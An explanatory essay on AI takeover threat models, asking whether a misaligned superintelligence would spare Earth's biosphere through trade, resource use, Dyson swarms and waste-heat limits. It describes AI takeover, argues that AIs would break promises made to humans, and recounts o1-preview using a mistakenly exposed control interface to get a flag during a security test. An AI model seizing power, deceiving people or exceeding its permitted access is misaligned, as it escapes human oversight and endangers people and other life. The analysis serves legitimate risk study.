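# Whether a misaligned superintelligence would spare Earth's biosphere

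## What would it mean for Earth to be spared?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have long worried that an AI far more capable than humanity could escape human control and take over the world. They write mostly about whether any people would survive, how many, and on what terms. A smaller body of writing, much of it in blog posts and their comment threads, is about other living things. Some contributors expect forests, oceans and wild animals to vanish as the AI takes the sunlight and raw materials they depend on. Others answer that Earth is a minute part of what such an AI could reach, so it would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, and even a very weak reason to do so might be enough.

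### After a takeover

The disagreement is about what happens after a misaligned superintelligence has taken over. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds humans in science, engineering and strategy. *The Problem*, a statement of the case for alarm, uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the AI exceeds humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. A superintelligence is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. A takeover has occurred when misaligned AI holds effectively all power over what happens on Earth. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, adds the conditions that no group of humans controls the AI and that the AI did not get its power by making deals with people and largely keeping them. These conditions exclude a dictator with an obedient superintelligence and an AI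 that gained its power through honest trade.

Nobody has settled how likely an AI takeover is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought high confidence was unwarranted in either direction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover as one danger among several, including the seizure of power by whichever people control the AI. But the question of what would happen to the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the conditions that sustain them) assumes that a takeover has occurred, so someone who gives takeover a one in a hundred chance can still hold a firm view on the answer.

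A misaligned AI would not have to be angry to be dangerous, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it a common misconception that it would have to be conscious. It needs goals and the means to pursue them. Its goals could threaten forests through instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals give an AI reasons to want the same things along the way. An AI that wants proofs of theorems can produce more of them with more computers, which take metal and power. An AI that wants only to keep one machine running for ever has a use for spare parts, backup power and defences, and there is no obvious amount at which more of them stops helping. In *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, plex (2024) argues that living things and machines both have uses for sunlight and atoms, and that living things would have little chance in the competition.

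This is only a tendency, though people sometimes state it as a law. An AI could in principle be misaligned and still want very little. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), which models an AI choosing between trading with humans and stealing from them, lists "misaligned" and "acquisitive" as separate assumptions. Greenblatt also allows that AIs might not want a fast industrial expansion, meaning the growth of factories, robots and power supply that build more of themselves, perhaps because they dislike change. But he worries that if several AIs share power, some may want the expansion anyway, and the others would have to bargain with them or fight them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an AI with a hundred strange goals would keep wanting more energy if even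 one of those goals could always be served a little better with more. Both arguments suggest that an AI's modest wants would be a fragile protection for Earth, but they don't prove that a misaligned AI must be greedy.

A misaligned AI might be indifferent, giving no weight, for or against, to the survival of humans or other life, but it need not be. It might also have acquired a very small but real preference that existing creatures survive, or have a specific use for them that would be unpleasant for them. Much of the argument about Earth is about which of these a failed attempt at alignment would produce.

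### Earth's energy budget

Nearly all life on Earth runs on sunlight, and a few round numbers show what an AI would take or leave. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher 2026) gives similar figures for the Sun and for human energy use. The last row of the table is Yudkowsky's figure, calculated at 100 watts per person.

| Flow of energy | Power in watts | Compared with the sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
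| The Sun's whole output | 3.8×10²⁶ | 2.2 billion times as much |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7×10¹⁷ | 100% |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2×10¹⁷ | about 70% |
| Energy that plants and algae fix | roughly 10¹⁴ | about 0.06% |
| Humanity's energy use | 2×10¹³ | about 0.01% |
| Metabolism of eight billion human bodies | 8×10¹¹ | about 0.0005% |

Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The rest warms land and sea, drives the winds and evaporates water. Photosynthesis captures less than a thousandth of the energy Earth absorbs, and almost every animal depends on that fraction for food. Wildlife also depends on the much larger share that keeps forests from freezing and brings them rain. Keeping eight billion people alive indoors would therefore take far less energy than sustaining the biosphere outdoors.

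All of this energy eventually leaves again as heat. Almost all the energy used by factories and computers also ends up as heat. A planet gets rid of heat by radiating it to space. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) explains that a large enough extra source of heat would warm the planet until it radiated enough to restore the balance. Humanity now uses energy at about one six-thousandth of the rate at which Earth absorbs sunlight, so twelve or thirteen doublings would make the two equal. That would be a lot of growth for a human economy, but it may not be for factories that build more factories.

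The Sun's whole output is another thirty-one or thirty-two doublings above the sunlight Earth absorbs, which is why an AI that wanted a great deal of energy would look beyond the planet. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960, and *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) notes that he was imagining a "biosphere" around a star. The workshop's report lists the attractions of space for large-scale computing: enormous room, practically unlimited energy, and no atmosphere or living things for the waste heat to harm.

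This would help Earth up to a point, since industry on the ground threatens the biosphere with heat, but industry around the Sun would block light that the biosphere needs. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* observes that a completed sphere would reduce the energy reaching Earth's surface and make the survival of other life much less probable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the same fear among people who think an uncontrolled superintelligence is incompatible with human life.

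The swarm could leave a gap to let sunlight reach Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, less than one part in two billion, and people on both sides of the argument cite this figure. One side argues that even a faintly kind AI could easily give up that much sunlight. Yudkowsky, whose essay gives the figure, replies that an AI with no wish to give up sunlight will not give up even that amount.

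Living things could also be burned for fuel, but over time they would yield much less energy than the sunlight that falls on them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suggests that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of one day's sunlight on that square metre. He was recalling the figure from memory and had not rechecked it. If it is right, a perfect solar collector on the same spot would match that yield in ten days. The planet is a much larger source of matter than the biosphere, with nearly twelve million tonnes of material for every square metre of its surface. If an AI took the planet apart for that material, ecosystems could survive only by moving elsewhere.

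### Five outcomes

People who say that Earth would be "spared" can mean quite different things. It helps to separate five outcomes, running from the most preserved to the least:

1. **Earth left intact.** Sunlight, climate and oceans stay within the range that present ecosystems tolerate, and wild animals go on living and dying much as they do now.
2. **A damaged but living Earth.** Heat, shade or construction kills off many species and perhaps whole types of ecosystem, but plants still grow outdoors and some wild populations still sustain themselves.
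3. **Reserves or enclosed habitats.** The open biosphere is gone, and some creatures live on in places that machines maintain, on Earth or away from it.
4. **Stored genomes, scans or simulations only.** Information about living things survives, and perhaps computers run some of it. No organism does.
5. **Nothing.** The AI keeps neither the creatures nor the records.

The order roughly follows the resources each outcome would require. In Greenblatt's ranking for humans, preserving Earth takes the most, keeping people physically alive takes less, and keeping them only as uploads (scanned minds running on computers) takes less still. The same should hold for other species, since an enclosure needs less room and light than a planet, and a file needs less than an enclosure. An AI's preference could therefore be strong enough for it to maintain a reserve but too weak for it to preserve the biosphere.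 In Greenblatt's human example, an AI that cared extremely little about people might still keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, so an argument that humans would survive is not enough to show that whales would.

Much of the public disagreement comes from classifying these outcomes differently. In the comments on Soares's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even tiny preferences would decide the matter. Soares agreed that an AI might save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, and he would not rule out a small human future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He had not thought much about which was most likely, because his concern was losing the rest of the universe. Carl Shulman, who largely sided with Christiano, answered that most people care more about whether they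 and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The exchange was partly about AI motives and partly about words, since a zoo can be counted either as survival or as part of a catastrophe.

It is harder to decide what counts as being spared for wildlife than for people. Greenblatt does not count an upload as a death if the person consents, or would consent on reflection. That rule is workable for humans, but it is hard to see how anyone would apply it to a heron. Stored genomes might satisfy someone who wants to prevent the permanent loss of species, but they do nothing for the animals alive at the time. Many conservationists would see an enclosed habitat as the end of wild nature, however well the machines ran it.

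Some cases fall between the five. Soares remarks that humans who set out to preserve the environment might well remake it in the process, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals, and that an AI that cared slightly about people might likewise keep an altered version of them. A rainforest altered in this way could look intact from orbit but contain few of the animals that live there now. Drescher, who writes about the welfare of wild animals, suggests that a superintelligence that wanted above all to reduce suffering might design gentler ecosystems, or keep none at all if it judged biological life to be bad on balance. Concern for animals can therefore conflict with a wish to keep the biosphere. "Spared" is best read as describing what survives, without implying that survival is good for the creatures involved.

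Any claim that Earth would be spared needs to specify both an outcome and a length of time. Greenblatt counts human extinction as a result of takeover only if it happens within 300 years. A biosphere that lost its sunlight after 400 years would pass that test, but geologists would not consider it spared. An AI can also move down the list at any time, for example from keeping reserves to keeping only records, but it cannot restore a species that has no surviving organisms and no stored genome.

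### The debate in dates

- **2023:** Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life from Earth; Christiano replies that even tiny preferences could outweigh the gain.
- **May 2024:** plex argues that nature would not outlive humanity if a misaligned superintelligence wiped humans out.
- **September 2024:** Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight, published by MIRI, draws replies about whether an AI might be slightly kind.
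- **2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares bring the wider case to a general readership in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **2025:** Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research during the discussion of the book, argues that many people would die in a takeover but that complete human extinction is unlikely.
- **May 2026:** Drescher works through what waste heat and a Dyson swarm would do to Earth and its animals.

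## Would an indifferent superintelligence leave Earth alone or trade with it?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024), Yudkowsky argued against a view popular among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They believed the solar system is so large that superintelligences would not need Earth's resources and would leave the planet alone. The post he was answering rejected the idea that anyone could make an AI care about humanity, so its argument depended entirely on the size of the solar system.

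### The price of a gap

Yudkowsky starts from what it would cost an AI to leave a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius d is the distance to the Sun, 1.5×10¹¹ metres. Earth, with a radius R of 6.4×10⁶ metres, blocks a disc on that sphere. Its share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

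πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4×10⁶ / 3.0×10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5×10⁻¹⁰

The gap would reduce the AI's income by that fraction. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and gets $77.18. Using wealth instead of income doesn't affect the comparison, because permanently giving up a fixed fraction of income reduces wealth by the same fraction. Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he gave $77 each to random projects until his money ran out, he would fund about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible projects.

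The reasoning is hard to fault for an AI that is truly indifferent. Collectors covering the gap that would let sunlight reach Earth would take about as many resources to build as the same area elsewhere in the shell and yield as much power, so if the rest of the shell was worth building, that piece would be too.

Yudkowsky is arguing only against the inference from "the solar system is large" to "an AI that doesn't care about us will leave us alone". He doesn't claim that Arnault has never done any good, or that the essay proves AIs will fail to care about people, which he believes on other grounds.

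He adds that anyone who could make a superintelligence care about people would hardly need the solar system to be large, because human bodies use so little power. The biosphere uses far more, so whether the AI spared wildlife would depend more on the resources it had elsewhere. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that an AI could also reach other stars and galaxies, which would shrink Earth's share of its resources by a further factor of about 10²⁰. The smaller share would matter a great deal to an AI with a faint wish to keep Earth, but not to an indifferent one, which would still be giving up resources for something it didn't want.

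### Would an AI ever have enough?

The argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight it could get. An AI content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to build the shell. Yudkowsky thinks the market would work against such AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, a competitor would carry on. Similarly, some people stop working once they have made a million dollars, but others still build business empires.

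Yudkowsky also expects training to produce persistence, which an AI would need for the kind of work AI companies advertise, such as curing cancer. His example is a security test of o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. The model had to break into a target computer and read a hidden piece of text called a flag, but a fault kept the target from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the flag. OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, and Yudkowsky argues that this teaches a model to notice errors, back up and try another route.

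A model can work doggedly for one flag and then stop, so persistence at a task does not show that its goals are unlimited. But Yudkowsky argues that even a satisficer, an agent that aims only for a good enough result, may find that the easiest way to get one is to build a maximizer, an agent that always wants more. Nothing in the satisficer's goal forbids this. He also thinks that goals without limits on space, time and effort are simpler than goals with such limits, so training is more likely to produce them.

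Yudkowsky wrote that the chess program Stockfish tries to keep every pawn, and that a version that let some go would be more complicated to build. Commenters replied with counterexamples from other games. AlphaGo, a program trained to win at Go by any margin, often gives away points late in a game it is sure to win and finishes half a point ahead. HexHex, which plays the board game Hex, takes longer than it needs to finish once its win is certain. Its makers tried penalising slow victories, but the penalty either had no effect or made the program play worse. A system that doesn't pursue every gain can therefore be simpler to build when its objective has a ceiling. It is unclear whether this applies to a superintelligence, because AlphaGo gives up points only when nothing can go wrong any more, and an AI guarding something in an open universe might never be that sure.

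The commenter who brought up HexHex also doubted that the market would reward ruthless persistence, since businesses would rather buy an assistant that reports that a goal is out of reach than one that breaks into the testing equipment. These points count against the idea that every superintelligence would be insatiable. They are weaker objections to Yudkowsky's more modest premise that at least one of many would be, although the others might have reasons to stop it.

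### Arnault's charity

Some commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his charitable giving at about $100 million, which is roughly 0.06 percent of $170 billion and more than a million times the fraction Earth would need. So it would have been right to predict that so rich a man would spare a little for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky replied in a clarification added to the essay that the comparison was only about goals Arnault has no interest in. According to a commenter, an earlier version used Bill Gates and addressed charity directly, saying that Gates gives away a great deal, but for his own purposes, and still won't give the money to you.

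Others thought a stranger asking for cash was the wrong comparison. Sending $77 to everyone alive would cost over $600 billion, which Arnault doesn't have, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. One commenter thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Another observed that humanity would be asking to keep what it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift.

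A long reply, written as a speech by an imaginary future model called GPT-100, disputed that Earth would be a special case. If humans got a planet for being GPT-100's predecessors, then GPT-99, GPT-98 and all the models before them could claim one too. Humans never set aside Africa for the remaining wild primates, and mostly protected land when they gave up little by doing so. Someone answered that national parks probably take up at least as large a share of Earth's land as Earth does of the planets' total mass, about 0.2 percent.

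Everyone in these examples who gives something up cares at least a little about the result. The examples are good reasons to doubt that a powerful mind would be wholly indifferent, but they don't give an indifferent AI a reason to leave the gap open. Several commenters wished that Yudkowsky had answered Christiano, who argues directly that an AI might be slightly kind.

### The biosphere as fuel

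In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI could harvest energy from both the Sun and Earth, so the Sun's much larger supply would not be a reason to spare the biosphere. Harvesting the biosphere would be worthwhile if it yielded more energy than it took to collect, as some of it already does when people burn wood for heat. If the AI were going to block the Sun anyway, the forests would freeze, so it would lose nothing by burning them first.

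Living things store little energy, though. They contain very roughly a trillion tonnes of dry matter, most of it in plants, and a kilogram of dry plant matter releases about 18 million joules when it burns, for a total of about 2×10²² joules. The table compares this with three power supplies.

| Power supply | Time to deliver as much energy as all living matter holds |
|---|---|
| Collectors around the whole Sun | 0.00005 seconds |
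| All the sunlight reaching Earth | about 33 hours |
| Humanity's present energy use | about 30 years |

Soares said from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. Based on these numbers, the ratio is between one and two averaged over the planet, because the oceans hold very little living matter for their size, and four or five averaged over land. Ten is reasonable for a mature forest and may even be low.

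Biomass would therefore be most useful to an AI at an early stage. If the AI used as much power as humanity does now, the world's forests could supply it for about thirty years, though it could also use coal, uranium and solar panels. Once it had a Dyson swarm, it would collect as much energy as those forests hold in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares thought that even a small head start could be valuable, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach. Christiano agreed that burning the biosphere would speed things up slightly, but called the gain a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth habitable. He thought it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate as a by-product.

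Soares also expects an indifferent AI to kill people because they might build a second superintelligence to rival it. This reason doesn't apply to whales or forests, though the AI might still destroy them if they were in the way.

### Gains from trade and the loss of land

Earth might still be safe if its inhabitants had something to trade. People who hope for this often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's finding that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

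| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia spends 8 hours making the buns it sends and would have needed 9 to make the hot dogs it receives. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and would have needed 20 to make the buns. Both gain because Freedonia makes buns two and a half times as fast as Sylvania but hot dogs only about 1.7 times as fast.

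The calculation compares trade with self-sufficiency but leaves out conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If Freedonia cared only about saving hours, and could save two by seizing Sylvania's fields and working them with its own machines, even after counting the hours spent on the invasion, it would invade. Yudkowsky cites the European settlement of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land. Trade would protect Earth only if its inhabitants could turn their sunlight into something the AI valued more than what it could make from the same sunlight, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

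Sherrinford (2024), in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, thinks this framing obscures the real gap in the argument, which is that Ricardo's theory assumes each party owns itself and can refuse to trade. Sherrinford imagines an evil double of Ricardo, whose model has the dictator of England conquer Portugal and order its people to make wine or cloth. If they refuse, they die, whereas in Ricardo's model they could fall back on self-sufficiency. The dictator should still give each country the work it is relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends on what the dictator wants.

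Even a party that can trade may not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage shows which tasks humans should do to maximize total output, but that this isn't enough to ensure that they flourish. A passage quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* describes AI becoming so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford food. Its writer expects governments to prevent this with limits or taxes, but after a takeover no human government would have the power to do so.

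Horses are the standard example. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) says that after tractors and engines reduced the need for draught horses, owners sent many to slaughter and several breeds declined sharply. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in some jobs, but their work was often worth less than their hay. According to a commenter on Sherrinford's post, the number of horses in the United States fell from a peak of about 20 million in 1912 to a low of 4.5 million in 1959, and is now around 6.65 million. Soares attributes the survival of horses to people who enjoy having them around, and an indifferent AI would not have that motive.

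Some economists and bloggers think humans will fare better than horses did. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to the comparison with horses in defence of his view that AI will not make human labour worthless. A discussion of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* gives three differences: engines could replace horses almost completely, while AIs and humans are less interchangeable; people can use new technology to become more productive; and people own the AIs and will spend the proceeds on things that other people make. Even if these points hold for human workers, the last two do not apply to wild animals any more than they did to horses, and a takeover would end human ownership of the AIs.

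One of Yudkowsky's critics made a different case for trade, arguing at length that violence has heavy downsides for whoever uses it. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it would lose more than it gained. Likewise, an AI that tried to kill people for their atoms would face resistance, break laws that other AIs might rely on, and get a reputation for preying on others, all for material it could find elsewhere. Opponents replied that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone and lose almost nothing by it. They also suspected that AIs would eventually agree among themselves to stop supporting humans who produced nothing. The critic answered that no natural line would separate humans from the many less capable AIs, so an AI that joined such an agreement might worry about being next.

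This argument is weaker for nature than for people. A forest can't fight back or sue, so taking it is risky only if somebody else defends it. If property law survived among the AIs, a forest would be safe as long as its owner preferred keeping it to selling it.

### What living nature could offer

A difference in power may not be the only obstacle to trade between very unequal creatures. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) disputes the explanation that ants have nothing to offer humans. She estimates that a colony could clean a small cafeteria's floor for about $5 a day, far less than a human cleaner would charge. A contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI* similarly argues that the usual barrier to trade is coordination, not power. A superintelligence might learn to coordinate with ants, bees or crows far better than people can. But building a machine for the job might take fewer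 resources, and a superintelligence could direct the animals without leaving them a habitat. A reply in the same discussion is that humans may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if mosquitoes could trade. On this view, people hold back mostly because they love nature, and an AI would not.

Without trade, the survival of living nature would depend on its being worth more to the AI in place than cleared away. Much of what ecosystems provide to people, such as pollination, clean water and breathable air, would be of little use to machines. The information in living things is a more likely reason to keep them. They carry the results of nearly four billion years of trial and error, including enzymes, materials, immune systems and ways of coordinating a colony, and a partial record of how these evolved.

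Chakrabarti (2025) argues for preserving Earth's life in a letter to future AIs, adapted from a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström and others. An AI that converts planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, perhaps including a reason to want Earth's life. Rebuilding a biosphere might take more resources than keeping one. Humans, as an advanced species that evolved, could also provide useful data if the AI later met biological aliens.

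Samples and scans would preserve much of this using very few resources. Suppose there are ten million species, with an average genome of a billion letters. At two bits a letter, one genome from each would take 2.5 petabytes, or about a hundred large hard drives. Storing genomes from a thousand individuals of each species, to capture genetic variety, would take a thousand times as much, which would still be trivial for a superintelligence. It could also keep frozen seeds and tissue.

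A genome, however, doesn't record the calls that a young whale learns from its elders, which fungi live on which roots, or how a reef responds to a hot summer. An AI would have to observe these things before it cleared the habitat, and it would first have to find the many species that nobody has described. It would probably miss some things without knowing which. A simulation built from its records would leave out whatever they had missed, so living ecosystems would still be useful for checking it. But the commenter who wrote the GPT-100 speech thought that simulations would suit an AI's research better than the real Earth, since it could optimise them and choose which period to run. As an experiment, natural evolution is also slow and uncontrolled.

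The biosphere's value as information would justify leaving it in place only if the AI learned more that way than by spending the same resources on something else. The sunlight reaching Earth could power research using about 8,500 times as much energy as humanity now uses. Leaving Earth intact might still teach the AI more in the early years, when it had surveyed little and had too few machines to use the extra energy. After a thorough survey, an archive and a few living reserves seem like a better use of resources.

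An AI that valued information very highly might still hesitate to destroy the biosphere, because sparing it would mean giving up so little sunlight. If the AI saw one chance in a billion that an intact biosphere would eventually reveal something worth as much as the Sun's whole output, the expected gain would be about twice the value of the sunlight given up. But it could make a similar guess about what it would discover by using that sunlight for computation, or by leaving Jupiter's storms undisturbed. The AI would have grounds to spare Earth only if it had some reason to expect more surprises from a living planet than from the alternatives, beyond what it had already copied.

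### Promises made before a takeover

People might let an AI grow powerful in return for a promise to leave Earth alone. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans should refuse even a deal in which the AI promises them a significant fraction of the universe's resources. Evolution gave people a distaste for cheating because a good reputation was useful in small groups whose members dealt with one another repeatedly, and AI training is unlikely to instill the same distaste. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because humans could no longer punish it.

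Even if the AI could bind itself and wanted to, the humans would have no way to distinguish a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. The paper compares them to someone considering a used car priced at $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should pay only when at least 80 percent sure that it works. The seller's assurances don't help, because a dishonest seller would give the same ones.

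Those who argue that a superintelligence wouldn't keep a deal with humans concede that weaker AIs may keep theirs, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people. A much smarter successor, though, might not feel bound by an earlier version's promises. They also accept that sufficiently capable minds could make binding agreements with each other. In 2014, researchers at MIRI described a program called FairBot, which examines another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Humans can't inspect an AI this way, so they can't offer it the same kind of deal.

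Concern for its reputation may give an AI a reason to spare Earth. The critic who defended trade in Yudkowsky's comments argued that a completely selfish agent would generally obey the law, because others refuse to deal with cheats. Chakrabarti suggests that sparing Earth could show future partners, perhaps including distant ones, that an AI respects property. If several AIs shared power after a takeover, each might want the others to see it keep its word. But the others might not distrust it for breaking a promise to humans. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes an AI that deals honestly only with those who can detect cheating, and other AIs might still consider such an AI a safe partner.

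A promise to spare Earth would at least take far fewer resources to keep than the deal discussed above. That could matter to an AI with even a slight attachment to keeping its word, but such an AI would no longer be indifferent in the relevant way. The promise would also cover only what the human negotiators asked for, and people bargaining for their lives might accept secure housing and food without asking for the forests to be protected.

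## How much industry could Earth carry before its wildlife died of heat?

If an AI had no reason to protect Earth, the biosphere would last only while the AI's factories stayed too small to wreck it. Waste heat sets one limit on their size, whatever the AI wants, because Earth has to radiate all of it to space.

### From power to temperature

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. A motor loses some of its energy to friction, and the rest becomes heat when whatever it moves comes to a stop. A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat as it runs. More efficient machines get more work out of each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat. The exceptions are small, such as the energy stored in refined metals or carried into space by light and rockets. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), which examines how an industrial species might overheat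 its planet, treats waste heat as roughly equal to energy use. Even if engineers could keep nine-tenths of the energy from becoming heat, growing industry would reach the same temperature after its energy use doubled just over three more times.

A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth's surface averages about 288 K (15 °C), and the planet absorbs 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If industry adds P watts, the temperature T has to rise until the outgoing radiation matches the larger supply of heat:

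(T / 288)⁴ = 1 + P / (1.2×10¹⁷)

Earth radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so 1 percent more heat raises the temperature by only a quarter of 1 percent, or 0.7 K. The table applies this arithmetic to four levels of industry. The last row is calculated more simply, as the extra power that a bare surface at 100 °C would need if it radiated straight to space.

| Level of industry | Power in watts | Added heat per square metre | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings from today |
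|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's energy use | 2×10¹³ | 0.04 W | 0.01 K | 0 |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2×10¹⁵ | 2.4 W | 0.7 K | 6 |
| A thousand times today's use | 2×10¹⁶ | 39 W | 11 K | 10 |
| Earth radiating at 100 °C | 4.4×10¹⁷ | 860 W | 85 K | 14.4 |

The equation leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam compared their version of it with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions that released 1.2 watts per square metre. The equation gave 0.36 K of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The gap is probably wider over the long run. Doubling carbon dioxide traps nearly 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect it to cause about 3 K of warming eventually. At that rate, industry that released heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would eventually warm the planet by nearly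 2 K. That is similar to the effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added so far, which Balbi and Lingam put at 2.7 watts per square metre.

Ecological models suggest that with 6 K of rapid warming, the loss of some species would drag down others until biodiversity collapsed worldwide. At 10 to 12 K, heat stress would make large areas uninhabitable for most mammals. By the equation, industry would cause 6 K of warming at about 500 times today's energy use, though with feedbacks it might take only 200 times. Energy use would reach those levels after eight or nine doublings.

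### The runaway greenhouse

Beyond a certain point, the fourth-power law no longer limits the warming. Today some of the heat from the ground escapes directly to space at infrared wavelengths that water vapour barely absorbs. As the surface warms, more water evaporates, and eventually the vapour blocks those wavelengths too. Only the upper part of the weather layer can then radiate to space, and its temperature stays about the same however hot the ground becomes, so the planet can't lose heat any faster. If it takes in heat faster than it can lose it, the surface keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. According to *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), this probably happened to Venus, which receives nearly twice as much sunlight as Earth.

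Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, calculated the ceiling at 282 watts per square metre. Earth now absorbs about 239. Over the whole planet, the difference of 43 watts per square metre comes to 2.2×10¹⁶ watts, or about 1,100 times humanity's energy use. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites ceilings of 276 and 293, and older models reached 310. Which figure is right makes little difference, because growing industry that reached the lowest ceiling would reach the highest before its heat output doubled again. The heat doesn't have to come from the Sun. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) describes planets that would be safe with starlight alone but pass the ceiling because tides heat them too.

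Subtracting 239 from 282 probably overstates the safety margin, because a warmer and wetter planet also absorbs more sunlight. In the simulations by Goldblatt and colleagues that best resemble the real Earth, outgoing heat exceeds absorbed sunlight by at most 24 watts per square metre as the planet warms. Industry that added more heat than that, about 600 times today's energy use, would leave no stable temperate climate. Greenhouse gases shrink the margin to 18 watts in a high-emission scenario for 2100 and to 8 watts, or about 200 times today's energy use, in an extreme one.

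Goldblatt and colleagues modelled a single column of air without clouds and imitated low clouds by making the ground more reflective. The three-dimensional model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) gives a similar answer. In it, the runaway begins when average incoming sunlight reaches 375 watts per square metre, compared with about 340 today. At Earth's present reflectivity, the planet would then absorb about 24 watts more per square metre. The threshold was higher than in earlier work, and *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) attributes this mainly to regions of dry air, through which heat escapes more easily. The close match between the two figures is partly luck, since nobody knows how clouds would behave on a planet so hot. But most of these estimates put the danger between 200 and 1,800 times today's energy use,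 which is eight to eleven doublings.

Goldblatt and colleagues don't expect greenhouse gases from human activity to cause a runaway. In the Eocene, about 50 million years ago, Earth was about 10 K warmer and had much more carbon dioxide than people are likely to add, yet it kept its oceans. The Eocene is less reassuring about waste heat, which has no natural upper limit if industry keeps growing. A runaway could be permanent. In their cloudless model, a steam atmosphere absorbs 294 watts of sunlight per square metre, more than it can radiate, so it would stay hot even if every factory shut down.

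### Boiling the oceans

People who write about AI takeover often mention boiling oceans. The oceans hold about 1.4×10²¹ kilograms of water at an average of roughly 4 °C, and heating all of it to 100 °C takes about 5×10²⁶ joules. Even if none of the industrial heat escaped, industry at the highest level in the table, 4.4×10¹⁷ watts, would need about 40 years to supply that much. Turning the water into steam would take six times as much energy, or another 230 years. At a thousand times today's energy use, the oceans would take about 850 years to reach boiling point.

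Earth's wildlife would die of heat before the fuel ran out. Fusing the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in seawater could release tens of thousands of times the energy needed to heat the oceans to boiling point. As steam built up, it would raise the air pressure and therefore the boiling point, so the oceans would evaporate from the surface and might never boil.

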